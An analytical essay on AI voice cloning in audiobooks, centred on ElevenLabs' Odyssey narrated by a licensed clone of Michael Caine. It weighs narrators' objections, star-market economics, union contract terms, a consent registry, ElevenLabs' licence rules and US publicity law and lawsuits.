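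"Adaptation" is also an awkward description of the audiobook. In comments to Variety, reported by Dark Horizons, Blank called it "another retelling" that "does justice" to the story. Joyce moved the story to Dublin and Kubrick took little more than the idea of a long voyage, whereas ElevenLabs kept Bryant's translation and added voices, music and effects. The performance is the new part, and we can't judge its quality from the long history of rewriting Homer. Mendelsohn's approval depended on that quality, since he welcomed AI if it could "bring out everything that is wonderful in this work".

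### The listener's choice

Blank answered doubts about quality by saying that "audiences will decide". "No one's forcing this in our ears," he told Alter. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle what good narration is. People who dislike the recording can turn it off, and if enough of them do, companies will stop making recordings like it.

For that to work, listeners have to know what they are choosing. Those who found *The Odyssey* through the publicity did know, since ElevenLabs put "AI voice" in the headline of its announcement. Someone browsing the app's catalogue might not, because the credit line there names Caine without mentioning AI. Amazon says it clearly labels its computer-narrated audiobooks. ElevenLabs could easily fix the problem by copying the credit from ElevenReader's landing page. The objection is therefore to how the company labelled this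 recording, not to the principle of licensing voice clones.

Price is harder to deal with. The clone's *Odyssey* is free, while Audible's British site has offered McKellen's recording for £14.58, or free to people who start a trial subscription. People who pick Caine's clone may prefer it, or may prefer not to pay, and the 39,400 listens on ElevenReader don't show which. A fairer test would be to offer both recordings, clearly labelled, at the same price and see which one people finished.

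Defenders can say that a low price is a benefit in itself, and for a student with no money it clearly is. They could add that free editions of classics have existed for years without anyone calling them unfair. But ElevenLabs gave this audiobook away as advertising, and a narrator who has to earn a living from recordings cannot match that offer. The audiobook's popularity shows only that people will try a free recording with a famous name on it.

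The *Odyssey* is in one respect an unusually good case for Blank, because listeners who dislike the clone can choose one of several human readings. By contrast, if an old HarperCollins series exists in audio only because of AI, listeners who refuse the synthetic voice have no audiobook.

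## The case against AI narration by famous voices

Opponents of recordings like *The Odyssey* argue that narrators who had no part in Caine's deal may lose jobs because of it. They also argue that a clone, however pleasant it sounds, may be unable to do what a narrator does. As clones improve, this artistic objection may weaken, but human narrators stand to lose more work.

The critics have interests of their own. Edoardo Ballerini and Adam Verner narrate books for a living, and Emily Wilson's translation is sold as an audiobook read by Claire Danes, which now competes with a free one.

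### Fewer books for everyone else

Ballerini, a prominent American narrator, told Alter that celebrity clones are a slippery slope. Publishers "will simply license those voices for more and more projects", he said, leaving "fewer possibilities for everyone else". Caine's consent does not answer this objection, because the narrator a publisher would otherwise have hired is not a party to his contract. ElevenLabs could double Caine's fee and let him approve every line, and that narrator would still be no better off.

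Someone who loses out to a competitor has not usually been wronged, though. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality, a harm to outsiders that occurs only through the market. Ballerini therefore needs a reason to treat a clone differently from a very good rival.

In *Why AI Narrators Will Never Be Able to Tell a Real Human Story*, Verner, who has recorded 800 titles, says most full-time narrators can manage about fifty a year. He is usually booked two to four months ahead, so he often turns down rushed jobs, which go to other narrators. He has also gotten work that others were too busy to take. A clone is always available, and it can't lose its voice, as Verner did after COVID-19. If publishers commission 1,000 books a year and all want the same human narrator, they still have to hire at least twenty people. With a clone, they could in principle use one voice for all of them.

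*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a simulated labour market, where work became concentrated among the winners because they could do several jobs at once. The simulation did not involve voices, so it is only an analogy.

Each licence also looks harmless by itself. Caine's *Odyssey* probably cost other narrators very little income, and the next star can say the same about the next book. But many such licences could leave a few dozen voices reading most new audiobooks without anyone having decided that they should. According to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), actors and labour advocates fear that even consensual cloning could shift bargaining power towards studios and platforms. A studio can more easily refuse a narrator who asks for a higher fee when a famous clone is available the same afternoon.

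It is unclear whether these recordings will lead to wider use of cloned narrators. The recordings with Garland's, Olivier's and Caine's cloned voices are a handful of public-domain classics, and they came from ElevenLabs, not from publishers looking for a cheaper narrator. Verner's example of Edward Herrmann, an actor and prolific narrator who died in 2014, is more worrying. His estate had his voice cloned and is now producing new titles with it.

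Critics also dispute the claim that AI mostly narrates books that would otherwise have no audio edition. In Publishers Weekly's *The Audiobook Business Learns to Embrace AI*, Allessi, an audio executive, said the five biggest publishers have already recorded most of their backlist titles or licensed them to specialist audio companies. If so, a big publisher that wanted to use a star's clone heavily would have to use it largely on new books, the ones human narrators depend on. Smaller publishers and foreign-language lists may have more unrecorded titles.

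### What fame adds

Some of these objections would apply to any automation. Jason Johnson, who narrated from a home studio, began losing business in early 2023, when Apple released a catalogue of AI-narrated books, according to Christianity Today's *As AI Became Popular, One Audiobook Business Sank* (2026). No celebrity was involved. A publisher that only wants the cheapest voice has no reason to pay for Caine's, so anyone whose only concern is cheap narration should worry more about anonymous voices.

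Still, Johnson expects some demand for human narrators to survive, as it has for vinyl records. A narrator competing with an anonymous AI voice can hope that listeners will pay for a performer they like, but a celebrity clone competes for those listeners too.

The economist Sherwin Rosen worked out why small advantages can matter so much in such markets. As Schulze, in *Superstars*, explains, Rosen assumed that each performance has a fixed cost for the audience, whatever its quality. For an audiobook, the main one is time. A listener choosing between narrators therefore compares

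(price + fixed cost) / quality

and picks the lowest result. Suppose someone values the time an audiobook takes at $50. A recording that costs $10 and has a quality of 10 works out at $6 per unit of quality. A narrator with a quality of 11 could charge $16 and still match that, since (16 + 50) / 11 is also 6. These numbers are invented, but they show how being 10% better could justify a price 60% higher. If the better narrator can also serve every listener at once, the second-best may have few customers left.

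Recording created much of this problem long before AI. As the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* points out, before the phonograph a town's best singer might be the best its residents would ever hear. Afterwards, they could buy Enrico Caruso's records. Audiobook narrators benefit from the same technology, so they can hardly object to one performance reaching millions of people. But Caruso had to sing each song at least once, while a cloned voice can narrate a book its owner never read aloud. This difference is the best reason to think Ballerini is describing something new.

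A famous narrator's advantage need not come from skill. Schulze summarises the economist Moshe Adler's argument that people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about him and find others to discuss him with. Someone who starts out slightly better known can then become a star without being more talented. Caine is already known from decades of films, and a lesser-known narrator cannot catch up by narrating better. Schulze also describes a study of 115 singers, which found that a richer voice increased record sales, but by much less than the difference in quality, and that film appearances also affected success. However, Schulze doubts that vocal richness is a good measure of talent in popular music, and mentions Bob Dylan.

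Ballerini's opponents can also draw on the theory. Rosen's model predicts only two or three film superstars of each sex, but Schulze notes that there are far more because tastes differ and people like variety. Few listeners, for example, would want Caine to narrate a teenage girl's diary. Adler points out in *Stardom and Talent* that a star may earn more by charging a few buyers a high price than by charging everyone a low one. If Caine's representatives want his voice to stay special, they have a good reason to turn down most books. Ballerini's prediction is more likely to come true if famous voices become cheap.

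Narrators often hear that performers have always had to adapt, as silent-film actors did when sound arrived. Verner replies that those actors could learn a new way of performing, whereas cloning "may be a business adaptation, but not a performance adaptation". Henrietta Meire, who has narrated over 350 books, is less opposed. In Kang (2025), *AI Reads (and Translates) Audiobooks*, she wonders whether narrators could license their own clones for jobs they need but do not much want. That might help Meire, but it would do less for beginners, who get their start on jobs that established narrators do not have the time or interest to take.

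### What narrators do with a text

Wilson objects on artistic grounds. She told Alter that translation and other kinds of interpretation are largely a matter of "human judgment". With a human narrator, she said, "the voice and the thinking behind the character can emerge" as the performance goes on. She found it hard to see how AI could do that.

Two speeches in the *Odyssey* are a good test of this, because the narrator has to remember how he read the first when he reaches the second. In Book 1, Telemachus, who is barely grown up, tells his mother Penelope to go back to her loom because speaking is men's business. In Book 21 he sends her away again in almost the same Greek words, except that the subject is now the bow that his father is about to use on her suitors. A narrator could make Telemachus sound like a boy trying out authority in the first speech and like a man who has it in the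 second. The narrator could also make him sound just as unsure both times, which would be bleaker.

Narrators describe their work in similar terms. Meire compares a narrator to a translator. Ballerini told Amex Essentials that narration is a branch of acting in which "you play every part, including the scenery". He said he would give Russian accents to Russian gangsters in a thriller, but thought accents would sound ridiculous in *War and Peace*.

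Verner teaches students to look for what the text leaves unsaid. He tells them that even in a third-person novel the narrator is a person, and that they should name him and work out why he is telling the story, to whom and why now. A colleague of his was struggling with a dry, technical book about a rare cancer until she read in the acknowledgements that the author's mother had died of it. Audiobooks rarely include the acknowledgements, so listeners would probably never have heard that page, but she learned from it how to read the rest.

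Ballerini also thinks a narrator should disappear behind the text, and that something is wrong if an audiobook is "all about the narrator". That objection applies to the Caine recording, whose publicity was mostly about him. But it applies equally to McKellen's and Danes's recordings, so it is an argument against celebrity casting rather than AI.

### When producers make the choices

If narration is a series of judgments, it may not matter much whether the person making them also reads the text aloud. ElevenLabs says *The Odyssey* combines "human creativity and taste with AI audio tools", and four producers spent six weeks on it. They could have noticed the two speeches by Telemachus and regenerated the second until it sounded right.

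The novelist Audrey Auden directed the AI narration of her own fantasy series. In *Why I used AI voices to narrate my multi-POV fantasy series*, she recounts that she first tried ElevenLabs' software in 2024 but gave up because the voices still sounded robotic after many attempts. A year later, the newer model was good enough. She went through every word of her books to settle the rhythm, emphasis and emotion, and calls the results her "directorial choices". These audiobooks seem to reflect human judgment, since Auden knew what she meant better than any hired narrator.

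So Wilson's objection fails if it means that nobody interprets the text. It still applies to software that reads a book unchecked and to productions where someone checks only for mistakes. Careful direction takes many hours, so the recordings that save the most money will usually have the least of it.

Critics can reply that directing a clone is not the same as performing. Verner once began to cry while recording the part of a father whose son drowns at a pool party, and he kept reading. He had not planned it, and a producer might never have thought to ask for it. In Liptak, *Mechanical mockingbirds*, a narrator named Wong similarly values "unexpected human emotions that bypass the intellect".

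But speech models can surprise people too. A producer who generates a line ten times may get a catch in the voice that nobody asked for, and keep it. The listener might hear much the same thing in both cases, but Verner's voice broke because he was thinking about his own children.

### Sound and origin

Some objections to AI narration are about how it sounds, and others are about where it came from. Better models or more careful producers could fix problems of the first kind, such as flat intonation or characters who never develop. Wilson's objection seems to be mostly of this kind. She doubts AI's ability, and a good enough recording might persuade her.

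Verner objects to the origin of an AI narration. He concedes that a machine could perhaps imitate his breathing and his thickened voice as he read the drowning scene, but says it could not imitate the memories behind them. If Caine and his clone made identical recordings of the *Odyssey*, someone who cares only about sound would have no reason to prefer either. Verner would still prefer Caine's, and neither better technology nor a test showing that listeners can't tell the two apart could change that.

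Verner's best evidence comes from his childhood, when his father, who lived across the country, recorded stories on cassettes and mailed them to him. His father changed the last line of one poem to wish "to Adam a good night". A clone could say those words, but they mattered because his father had chosen them for him. His father died in 1993. One tape survives, and Verner finds the idea of cloning the voice on it repulsive. Eric Dane's family, by contrast, was glad to have a clone of his voice, although Dane himself had chosen to have it cloned.

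Origin may matter less when the narrator is a stranger. Ballerini thinks it matters just as much, and describes an audiobook as a "human-to-human relationship". Most people care about the origin of some things, and would rather have the letter a friend wrote than a perfect forgery. But many people who listen to a thriller while doing the dishes probably want it told well, and would not feel cheated to learn that no narrator had been moved by it.

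The objection may matter commercially even if only some listeners share it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that human origin can become more valuable when AI output is plentiful, partly because scarcity itself attracts buyers. Human narration could then be a selling point, provided listeners can tell which recordings have it.

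### A voice with no speaker

The critic Walker Larson objects to the origin of a cloned voice because, he argues, a voice with no speaker behind it deceives the listener. People normally take a voice as a sign that someone is there and means what they say. In Book 17 of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's old dog recognises him and dies. If the narrator's voice catches at that point, listeners will naturally assume that the scene moved somebody, but a clone cannot be moved.

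One reply is that listeners know what they are hearing if the recording is clearly labeled. Actors also often pretend to grieve, and nobody calls that lying. Larson's side can answer that an actor who pretends is still a person trying to affect an audience. But the producers who kept the take with the catch in the voice were also trying to affect an audience, though none of them is the person whose voice was cloned.

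This hardly matters with an anonymous voice, but listeners who hear Caine's voice have a particular person in mind. That makes Larson's charge more plausible for a celebrity clone, and a label may not entirely fix the problem. Amy Hume, who teaches voice to theatre students in Melbourne, recalls in Dawn's *Caine's Cockney Goes AI* that users of the 1960s chatbot Eliza confided in it even when they knew it did not understand them. Listeners could likewise know that Caine did not narrate the poem and still feel that he had.

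Hume argues that Caine licensed more than his voice, because audiences also hear his working-class background in it. Most actors of his generation learned a standard stage accent, but he kept his Cockney one, partly to "fight the class system in England". He might have had strong views on how Odysseus, a king disguised as a beggar, should talk to the swineherd who takes him in. The audiobook has his accent but not those views, and the producers made any decision about class in that scene.

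## The case for allowing voice clones under conditions

The main performers' unions in the United States and Britain accept that some of their members will license voice clones. They want performers to control what their clones do, and employers to pay for a clone's work much as they would for a recording session. In an article about the British union Equity's worries about cloned voices in audiobooks and advertising, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) raised the prospect of performers earning "passive income" from clones.

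### What performers' organisations ask for

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, negotiates its AI terms industry by industry. Its members approved a new film and television agreement on 4 June 2026. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*, producers now need consent before they use a digital replica (a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or likeness) to dub a performance into another language, and must protect replicas from unauthorised copying. Producers also stated that they do not intend to give human roles to wholly invented performers unless this adds "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported. That is a fairly weak promise, since producers will be the first to judge what counts as significant.

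Equity wants the American terms to become the minimum in Britain, according to The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026). In June 2026 it was still negotiating with Pact, the trade body for British producers. In December 2025 it had put pressure on Pact by asking 7,732 film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. IBC reported that turnout was 75.1% and that 99% of those voting said yes. Industrial action would need a second, statutory ballot. Equity has had more success in Wales, where it agreed AI protections with producers of Welsh-language television. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh TV performers secure landmark AI protections in new industry agreement* calls the deal probably one of the first of its kind in the UK.

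The US National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) has a one-page contract addition, the *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2026), that forbids the client to clone the performer or train AI on the recordings. It also forbids blending the performer's voice with others, "even if the generated voice is not recognizable". Without that clause, a company could mix several narrators' voices into one anonymous voice and argue that it had cloned none of them.

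The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association (PANA) is less accommodating. Its petition, *Keep Humanity in Storytelling! Support human narration of audiobooks!*, backs human narrators "over any and all synthetic recitations", but in practice it asks only for clear labels on synthetic voices. Publishers have accepted much the same principle. The Audio Publishers Association's *AI Narration Naming Guidelines for audiobooks* includes a category for authorised replicas and makes publishers responsible, in most cases, for identifying AI narration correctly. ElevenReader's catalogue credit for *The Odyssey* does not meet this standard.

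### The conditions in a union contract

SAG-AFTRA's (2025) contract for audio commercials is a practical example of the usual conditions. The union negotiated it with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents major advertisers and their agencies, and it runs until March 2028. SAG-AFTRA announced that members approved it, together with a companion contract, by 96.90% to 3.10%. The contract defines a digital replica as a program made from a performer's voice that can generate "new voice performances not previously rendered", so it covers voice clones like Caine's.

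One condition is that the performer consents to each use, because someone who agrees to "AI use" in general has little idea what the clone will say. Under the contract, a producer must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use and obtain signed consent, and must make reasonable efforts to do so 48 hours ahead. The producer needs fresh consent for any use beyond the description, and for anything that could offend a reasonable person unless the description explicitly included it.

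A performer who refuses can still lose the job. If a producer first mentions the clone at the recording session and the performer says no in good faith, the producer may end the engagement but has to pay for the day. A producer who asks earlier and is refused can presumably just hire someone else.

Requiring consent for every use would not work for the documents that ElevenReader's users import. NAVA's *fAIr Voices*, a pledge for companies that handle voice recordings, instead asks for "reasonable control" over the types of work a clone can do, with the limits agreed in advance. A narrator could then allow novels and private listening but exclude advertisements.

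One condition is pay comparable to a session, because producers would have a reason to stop booking people if clones were much cheaper. When a clone does work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract generally requires 1.5 times the minimum session fee for each commercial, plus the normal fees for using it. Time spent making the clone also counts as work.

Different rates apply to advertisements that change with the listener's location, the weather or the time of day. The Joint Policy Committee's *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* (2026) sets a fee of $600.60 for an hour's session and the same fee for each commercial made with a clone. Use fees range from $521.92 for four weeks to $1,670.15 for a year. A performer therefore earns $1,122.52 from a cloned commercial that runs for four weeks and $2,270.75 from one that runs for a year, plus half a session fee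 if the clone also voices the customised parts.

One four-week commercial on these terms pays about as much as the average voice in ElevenLabs' Voice Library had earned in total by November 2025, although advertising pays better than most voice work.

**Limits on time and purpose.** An open-ended licence could leave a performer competing with a clone of their younger voice, licensed at an old price. A producer can obtain advance consent for further commercials only if they are for the same advertiser and product line. The producer may keep the clone for as long as the contract allows the commercial to run, which is at most 24 months. After that, unless the performer agrees to an extension, the producer must delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days. The producer still owns the finished commercials.

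Audiobooks would need a different timetable because they can stay on sale for decades. A book could remain on sale after a two-year limit on the clone expired, but the publisher would need the performer's permission again to correct a chapter or make a sequel.

The contract is weakest on the right to withdraw. Its replica terms include no general right to cancel consent already given, and consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. The terms do suspend all consent to new performances during a strike, which prevents members' clones from doing the work the members are refusing.

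Other agreements go further. Under SAG-AFTRA's deal with Narrativ, an online platform where advertisers hire cloned voices, a performer who leaves can have both the clone and the recordings deleted. Ethovox, a voice company founded by Cissy Jones, lets performers end their agreements at 30 days' notice, but its customers keep the licences they already have. Some compromise like this is probably unavoidable, since few publishers would pay for an audiobook that the narrator could withdraw a month later.

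**Training should require permission.** Recordings can also help train a general speech model, which may compete with every narrator. Under the audio commercials contract, producers need the union's consent for this as well as the performer's. This is sensible because one person's recordings add very little to a model trained on millions of hours, so a performer might sell them for a small fee even though the model would affect the whole profession.

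Ethovox, for example, trains its voice model with performers' permission and gives them a percentage of the model's gross revenue. The performers divide this share according to the hours of recording each supplied (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). Someone who provided 10 of 1,000 hours would get 1% of the performers' share, which could be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on how well the model sells.

All of these conditions depend on performers finding out how their clones have been used. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of voice professionals, argues for adding accountability, along with privacy and reputation, to the more familiar demands for consent, credit and compensation. The audio commercials contract entitles performers to request a copy of any commercial that uses their clone. SAG-AFTRA's video game contract has a stronger rule.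 According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, employers must report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used a replica and how they calculated the performer's pay.

### The gap in audiobooks

SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have published a comparable agreement on audiobook clones in 2025 or 2026. It has organised audiobook producers one company at a time, so it may have to win terms on clones the same way. SAG-AFTRA reported that BeeAudio, the 27th producer to sign since 2008, agreed in an older contract to pay narrators $150 to $240 per finished hour.

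At the top rate, a narrator would earn $3,120 for a thirteen-hour *Odyssey*. If audiobooks had the same rule as commercials, a clone would cost one and a half times as much, or $4,680. These rates are out of date, but they suggest the rule would help lesser-known narrators, because it could remove a publisher's main reason for preferring their clones. It would make no difference to someone as famous as Caine, who can presumably get far more than the minimum.

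### The Human Consent Registry

On 23 June 2026, the day ElevenLabs released *The Odyssey*, the actor Cate Blanchett launched a free website where people can state how AI systems may use their identity. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reported that she launched it at the European Parliament and had founded the organisation behind it, RSL Media, with Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reported that the tool was available to people in the United States and the European Union, which would exclude most of Equity's members.

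Users verify who they are and then mark a use as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. At launch, this covered only their identity, which includes name, image, voice and movement, according to AI Magazine. Creative works, fictional characters and trademarks were to follow. A narrator could ban all cloning, or allow it in return for payment and a credit.

The registry converts these choices into signals that software can read. In an email to The Verge, reproduced in The Verge Today's *Rsl media human consent standard*, Walther said AI systems can find the standard through a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what they may collect. The system then looks up the person's choices in the registry. The choices apply to the voice "wherever it appears", which performers need because most recordings of them are on sites they do not control. But software that finds an unlabelled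 recording would first have to identify the speaker.

A company can also choose not to check for registered refusals. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) points out that the standard is voluntary, and Smithsonian magazine noted in the week of the launch that there was no clear method of enforcement. A registered refusal might make it harder for a company to plead ignorance later, but it can't stop anyone from making a clone.

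RSL Media has since become the Human Consent Foundation. Its website, *Protect Human Creativity*, explains that it changed its name partly because it is "not a licensing organization". The site now invites people to set permissions for their creative works as well as their identity. Kevin Huvane of Creative Artists Agency, a large talent agency, says on the site that the standard gives artists "clear, enforceable control". "Enforceable" seems premature, because the system only works if AI developers check the registry, and the listed supporters include Huvane's agency, Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks but no AI developer.

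### Stars, working narrators and minimum terms

A star who dislikes a licence's terms can turn it down and remain a star, but a working narrator may need the booking. NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices* acknowledges this and tells union members who find cloning language in a contract to take the job and report it: "Let the Union be the enforcer." Individual consent also doesn't address Ballerini's fear that famous voices will take other people's work.

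The unions answer that minimum terms protect performers collectively, a case Equity made in The Canary during its dispute with Pact. If every employer has to pay the minimum, nobody can pressure a struggling narrator into accepting less, and other performers do not have to compete with cheap clones. SAG-AFTRA's membership rules support this by forbidding members, however famous, to let their clones be used on non-union productions in any field the union covers, even as a favour to a friend.

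The audio commercials contract even offers some protection against synthetic voices that aren't clones of a real person. Advertisers may not use one mainly to save money. If they do, they must pay what a human performer would have earned into the union's health and retirement plans. This removes the saving, though the performer who lost the job doesn't get the money directly.

Minimum pay discourages cheap clones but does little to limit the use of famous voices. A publisher that wants Caine's voice already expects to pay well above the minimum, and the contract's replica terms don't limit how many commercials one clone may voice. Under a similar audiobook agreement, clones of a few stars could narrate hundreds of books a year without breaking any of its terms.

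Minimum terms also bind only the employers who sign them. In 2023, narrators complained that Apple may have used their recordings for machine learning under a clause in their contracts with Findaway, an audiobook company owned by Spotify. SAG-AFTRA got the practice stopped, even for old files, but AppleInsider reported that the halt covered union members. NAVA advises non-union actors to ask their agents to add its rider or to add it themselves, but a client who objects can choose another actor.

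SAG-AFTRA (2024) agreed terms with Narrativ, due to expire in March 2025, that made the company the union employer whenever an advertiser without a union contract hired a clone of a member's voice. An audiobook platform could do the same for small publishers, so that they paid union rates without negotiating their own contracts. But the platform would also need to apply those rates to its non-union voices, or publishers could avoid the minimum by choosing one of those instead.

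## What Caine agreed to and what the law requires

Caine's contract with ElevenLabs and his fee are private. However, the press release announcing the deal on 11 November 2025 describes what he agreed to, and ElevenLabs publishes its rules for how customers can use voices like his.

### The two permissions

According to ElevenLabs, Caine agreed to let companies ask to use his voice through the Iconic Marketplace and to let listeners have it read books, articles and PDFs in ElevenReader.

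On the marketplace, a company picks a voice and submits a request describing the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use, which the rights holder accepts or refuses. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* says the decision depends on the content, "brand fit" and the talent's availability, and that requests for high-profile people may take several weeks or longer. If the rights holder accepts, the two sides sign a licence for that project, which should set the permitted uses, territories and period. ElevenLabs lists audiobooks among the possible uses. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* says only verified performers and rights owners may offer a voice.

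The marketplace now lists 39 voices. Thirteen belong to characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, including Mr. Potato Head. Most of the 26 real people are dead, so an estate or an agency makes decisions about their voices. Caine is one of the few who can decide for himself. Alan Turing and Liza Minnelli were listed when the marketplace opened but no longer are, and ElevenLabs does not explain why.

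*The Odyssey* does not fit neatly under either permission. ElevenLabs is normally the go-between on the marketplace, but here it was also the customer. The app permission, as announced, is for software reading texts that listeners choose, which is quite different from a cast recording with a trailer and a publicity campaign. The company therefore needed either a separate agreement or a clause in the original contract covering its own productions. It very probably had one or the other, since Caine publicly endorsed the recording. The scope of the deal is less certain, because the Daily Beast reported that he licensed "his voice and likeness", while the 2025 press release mentions only his voice.

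The supporting cast consented in a different way. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), anyone who shares a clone in the library authorises other users to generate speech with it and has no right to approve each project. If the producers cast Penelope from the library on these terms, the woman behind the voice may not know that she is in the *Odyssey*. Contributors are paid for each use, except when the user is on a free plan.

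### Any book a listener likes

ElevenLabs' *ElevenReader Terms* (2025) include no step for the owner of a voice to approve the texts it is used to read in the app. They require users to be at least 18 and to have the rights to whatever they import, and they make users solely responsible for it. A single subscriber on a plan sold as "unlimited" can generate up to 24 hours of audio a day, nearly twice the length of the *Odyssey* audiobook, so reviewing every request for Caine's voice would take a large staff.

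Caine's protection comes from limits on how people can use the audio. The terms restrict ordinary listeners to personal, non-commercial use, and ElevenLabs' *Can I use content generated in ElevenReader for commercial use?* rules out exporting or distributing the audio. The company has applied similar limits to famous voices since 2024, when it added the voices of four dead film stars to the app. *Listen to your favorite books and articles voiced by Judy Garland* explained that these voices were for individual streaming, not for making content to share.

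ElevenLabs also limits which texts users can listen to. Its help page *Are there any limits on the types of content I can listen* applies the company's general policy on prohibited uses to everything users upload, and says that threats to child safety, illegal behaviour and hateful content may break it. The company looks for violations with automated systems, user reports and human reviewers. However, its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, disclaim any duty to monitor content. User reports also won't help much when the only listener is the person who requested the audio.

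Caine has agreed to a kind of use, private listening, rather than to particular books, so a listener can presumably use his voice for a memoir by someone he can't stand. This seems reasonable as long as the audio stays on the listener's phone, because nobody else is likely to think he chose the text. His lack of control over the text would matter much more if a listener recorded the audio and posted it. The terms forbid this, but it is easy to do with a second phone.

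### Death and termination

None of the published terms cover what happens to Caine's clone when he dies or when the licence ends. That depends on his contract, whose terms on this point are not public. A licence usually binds the estate of the person who granted it unless the contract provides otherwise, so ElevenLabs may well be able to go on using the voice after his death. This is one of the more important parts of the contract because Caine is 93.

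The rules for ordinary contributors are public. Contributors can remove a voice from the library at any time, but it stays available to existing users for a notice period. The contributor chooses the length of this period at the start and can later lengthen it but not shorten it. A longer period may bring a higher rate of pay. Users can keep using audio they generated before the period ended. If Caine's contract is similar, ending it would stop new recordings without affecting *The Odyssey*.

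Caine's lawyers presumably negotiated better terms than the general ones that apply to people who use ElevenLabs' software. Outside Europe, those users grant the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use recordings of their voice to run and improve its services and to develop new ones. They can delete the clone and opt out of future training, and the company promises not to "commercialize your voice on a standalone basis" without permission.

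Listeners could lose the audiobook too. The app's terms let ElevenLabs remove titles from the catalogue because of licensing restrictions. People who have bought a title generally keep access to it, but *The Odyssey* is free, and no other app carries it.

### Using a voice without permission in the United States

The main American protection is the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. It comes from state law, so its strength varies by state. Where it is weak, copyright does not help, because the sound of a voice cannot be copyrighted.

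The best-known case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, and her representative refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. It had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not show or name Midler. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states still ruled for her, holding that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product was a wrong under California's common law.

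California also had a statute on using people's voices, but the court thought it covered only Midler's actual voice, which the agency had not used. A clone is hard to classify under that reading because it is an imitation that software makes from real recordings of the person. After *Midler*, the distinction may not matter much to someone like Caine, who can also sue under the common law for an imitation.

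*Midler* is less useful to most narrators because it protects only voices that are distinctive and widely known, and a narrator who has recorded 800 audiobooks may be known to few people outside the trade. The case also concerned a commercial, whereas an audiobook is an expressive work with some protection under the First Amendment. American courts have used several tests to balance that protection against publicity rights.

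The Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), after a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act. The court allowed his claim, partly because people who could watch the act on television had less reason to pay to see it. An unlicensed voice clone used in place of a paid narrator would threaten the narrator's income in much the same way, although Caine never performed the *Odyssey*, so there was no performance of it to copy.

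Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, deals with cloning more directly. It defines a voice to include a simulation, as long as people can readily identify whose voice it is. The person does not have to be famous. The act also makes companies liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. That provision probably doesn't cover general software like ElevenLabs', which has many lawful uses.

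California and New York have concentrated on contracts. Since the start of 2025, laws in both states have made a clause allowing a digital replica unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate the terms. These laws could protect a narrator who signed a vague form years ago, but they are unlikely to affect Caine's contract, because he had retired and presumably had good advice.

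Separate rules apply after a person dies. In California, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a sound recording without the heirs' consent can owe at least $10,000, and this protection lasts for 70 years after death. New York tightened its consent rules for dead performers in December 2025.

But these rules may not help British stars. When the executors of Princess Diana's estate sued a maker of Diana souvenirs in California, an appeals court held in *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002) that the law of her home country decided whether she had publicity rights after death, and British law gave her none. On that reasoning, Laurence Olivier's estate might struggle to stop an unlicensed clone in California, and one day Caine's might too. An estate could still enforce its contract with ElevenLabs, but the contract would not bind anyone else.

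### What happened when voice actors sued

Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, audiobook narrators whose work competes with AI-narrated books like Caine's, sued ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court in August 2024, together with an author and publishers. In *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, they alleged that two of the company's stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were clones of the narrators' voices, made from audiobooks the two had recorded. They claimed that ElevenLabs had misappropriated the voices and bypassed the digital locks on the audiobooks. The parties settled on confidential terms, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

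*Lehrman v. Lovo* got further. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, had sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say the buyer told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio ads. Lehrman later heard a podcast in which a chatbot discussed the dangers of AI in what sounded like his voice. He and Sage concluded that the voice company Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

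In July 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected their trademark claims and their argument that a clone's new speech infringed copyright in the original recordings. American copyright law allows people to imitate the sounds on a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself. The judge allowed a narrower copyright claim, over Lovo's use of Sage's original recordings, to continue, along with claims for breach of contract, deceiving consumers, and violating New York's civil rights law. That law bars the use of someone's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and the judge read it as covering a digital clone.

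This is probably the most useful ruling so far for working narrators, because neither actor was famous and both could proceed with claims based on their voices alone. But it is preliminary. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and Lovo could still contest them.

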